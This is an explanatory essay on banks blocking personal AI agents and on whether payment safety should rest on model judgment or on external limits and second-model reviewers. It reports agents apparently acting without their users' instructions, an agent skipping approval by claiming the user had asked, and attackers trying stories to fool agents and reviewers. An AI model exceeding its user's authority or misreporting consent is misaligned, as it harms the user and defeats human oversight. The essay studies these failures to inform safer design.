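Bank of America also emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with AI agents. It warned that customers who do share them are "responsible for activity resulting from that access". This doesn't override federal protection against unauthorized electronic transfers, as Keverenge notes in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026). But it is hard to decide whether a payment is unauthorized when the customer gave the agent the password but not permission for that payment.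 Regulators are looking at whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) went further, telling customers on October 27 that it would block third-party personal agents from direct access to online banking, citing fraud and harm to consumers (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026). RBC acknowledged that this might disappoint the small share of clients who use such agents. The Bank of Montreal doesn't permit them either (BNN Bloomberg, *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns*, 2026), nor do CIBC and TD (MobileSyrup, *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns*, 2026).

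### Is blocking justified?

The main argument for blocking is that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent is doing. An agent with the customer's password can do anything the customer can, and the bank sees a valid login whether the agent is paying a bill or sending money to a thief. Bank sources told Mills that some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centers. These reports are anonymous and don't include the number of cases or the size of any losses, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But banks can object to password sharing without evidence of large losses, and most banks' rules already prohibited it.

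Blocking agents also has drawbacks. Agents could save customers money, as Forster points out in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (2026), and customers who have trouble using a bank's website may benefit more than most. Banks may also have commercial motives for blocking, since an outside agent could compare their prices with competitors' or replace their own AI services. Bank of America promoted its investments in AI in the same email that warned customers about other companies' agents.

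A block may also be hard to enforce, because banks that can't reliably tell an agent from a person will miss some agents and may lock out some people. Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage the risks of agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol to help identify them, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks have published principles for shopping by agents, but financial technology companies are already moving ahead, according to Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026). Identifying an agent would help a bank, but it wouldn't show whether the customer wants a particular payment.

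Banks have a strong case for blocking shared passwords, because there are safer ways to give an agent access, but a weaker case for keeping agents out entirely. A bank could let the agent read the account and prepare the plumber's payment, then ask the customer to approve it in the bank's app. This would keep most of the convenience without letting the agent move money alone. Until a bank offers such a connection, customers who want an agent's help with bills may have to either share a password or do the work themselves.

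### Should models learn judgment, or should software enforce the rules?

People who favor better judgment can point to the cases that a payment rule misses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed within its budget and still paid every duplicate charge, and agents forwarded meeting notes without noticing the passwords in them. Nobody can write a rule for every such case in advance. Strict rules also cause errors, such as blocking a payment to a plumber who really has changed banks.

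The argument for enforcing limits outside the model is that the model's judgment can fail when it matters most. An attacker can try many stories and needs only one to work, while a $400 limit stays the same whatever the model believes. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a study of agents in financial markets, Gong (2026) argues for "bounded autonomy", expanding the range of actions people can safely delegate instead of giving agents as much freedom as possible. On this view, limits make agents more useful because a user can hand over more work when the worst outcome is tolerable.

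The two approaches work best on different questions. Records can show whether the plumber's account is on the list and whether the amount is within the limit, so there is little reason to leave those questions to a model. Deciding whether the bill is fair, or whether an attachment contains something private, takes judgment. Combining an outside check with the model is also stronger than combining a refusal and a confirmation that both depend on the same model, because the check and the model fail for different reasons. That advantage disappears if the check relies on what the agent reports. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, the agent's claim that the user had asked for an action was enough to skip approval.

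A second model can also review the agent's exact action before it happens, as OpenAI's Auto-review does for some of a dot's actions. The language models that caught 98% of attacks from ASU's cards suggest that this can work well, but they faced a small, fixed set of attacks, and real attackers would adapt to the reviewer. It is reasonable to use a second model to decide which payments to bring to the user's attention. A fixed limit is safer for a payment the user couldn't afford to lose, because an attacker who fools both models still can't exceed it.
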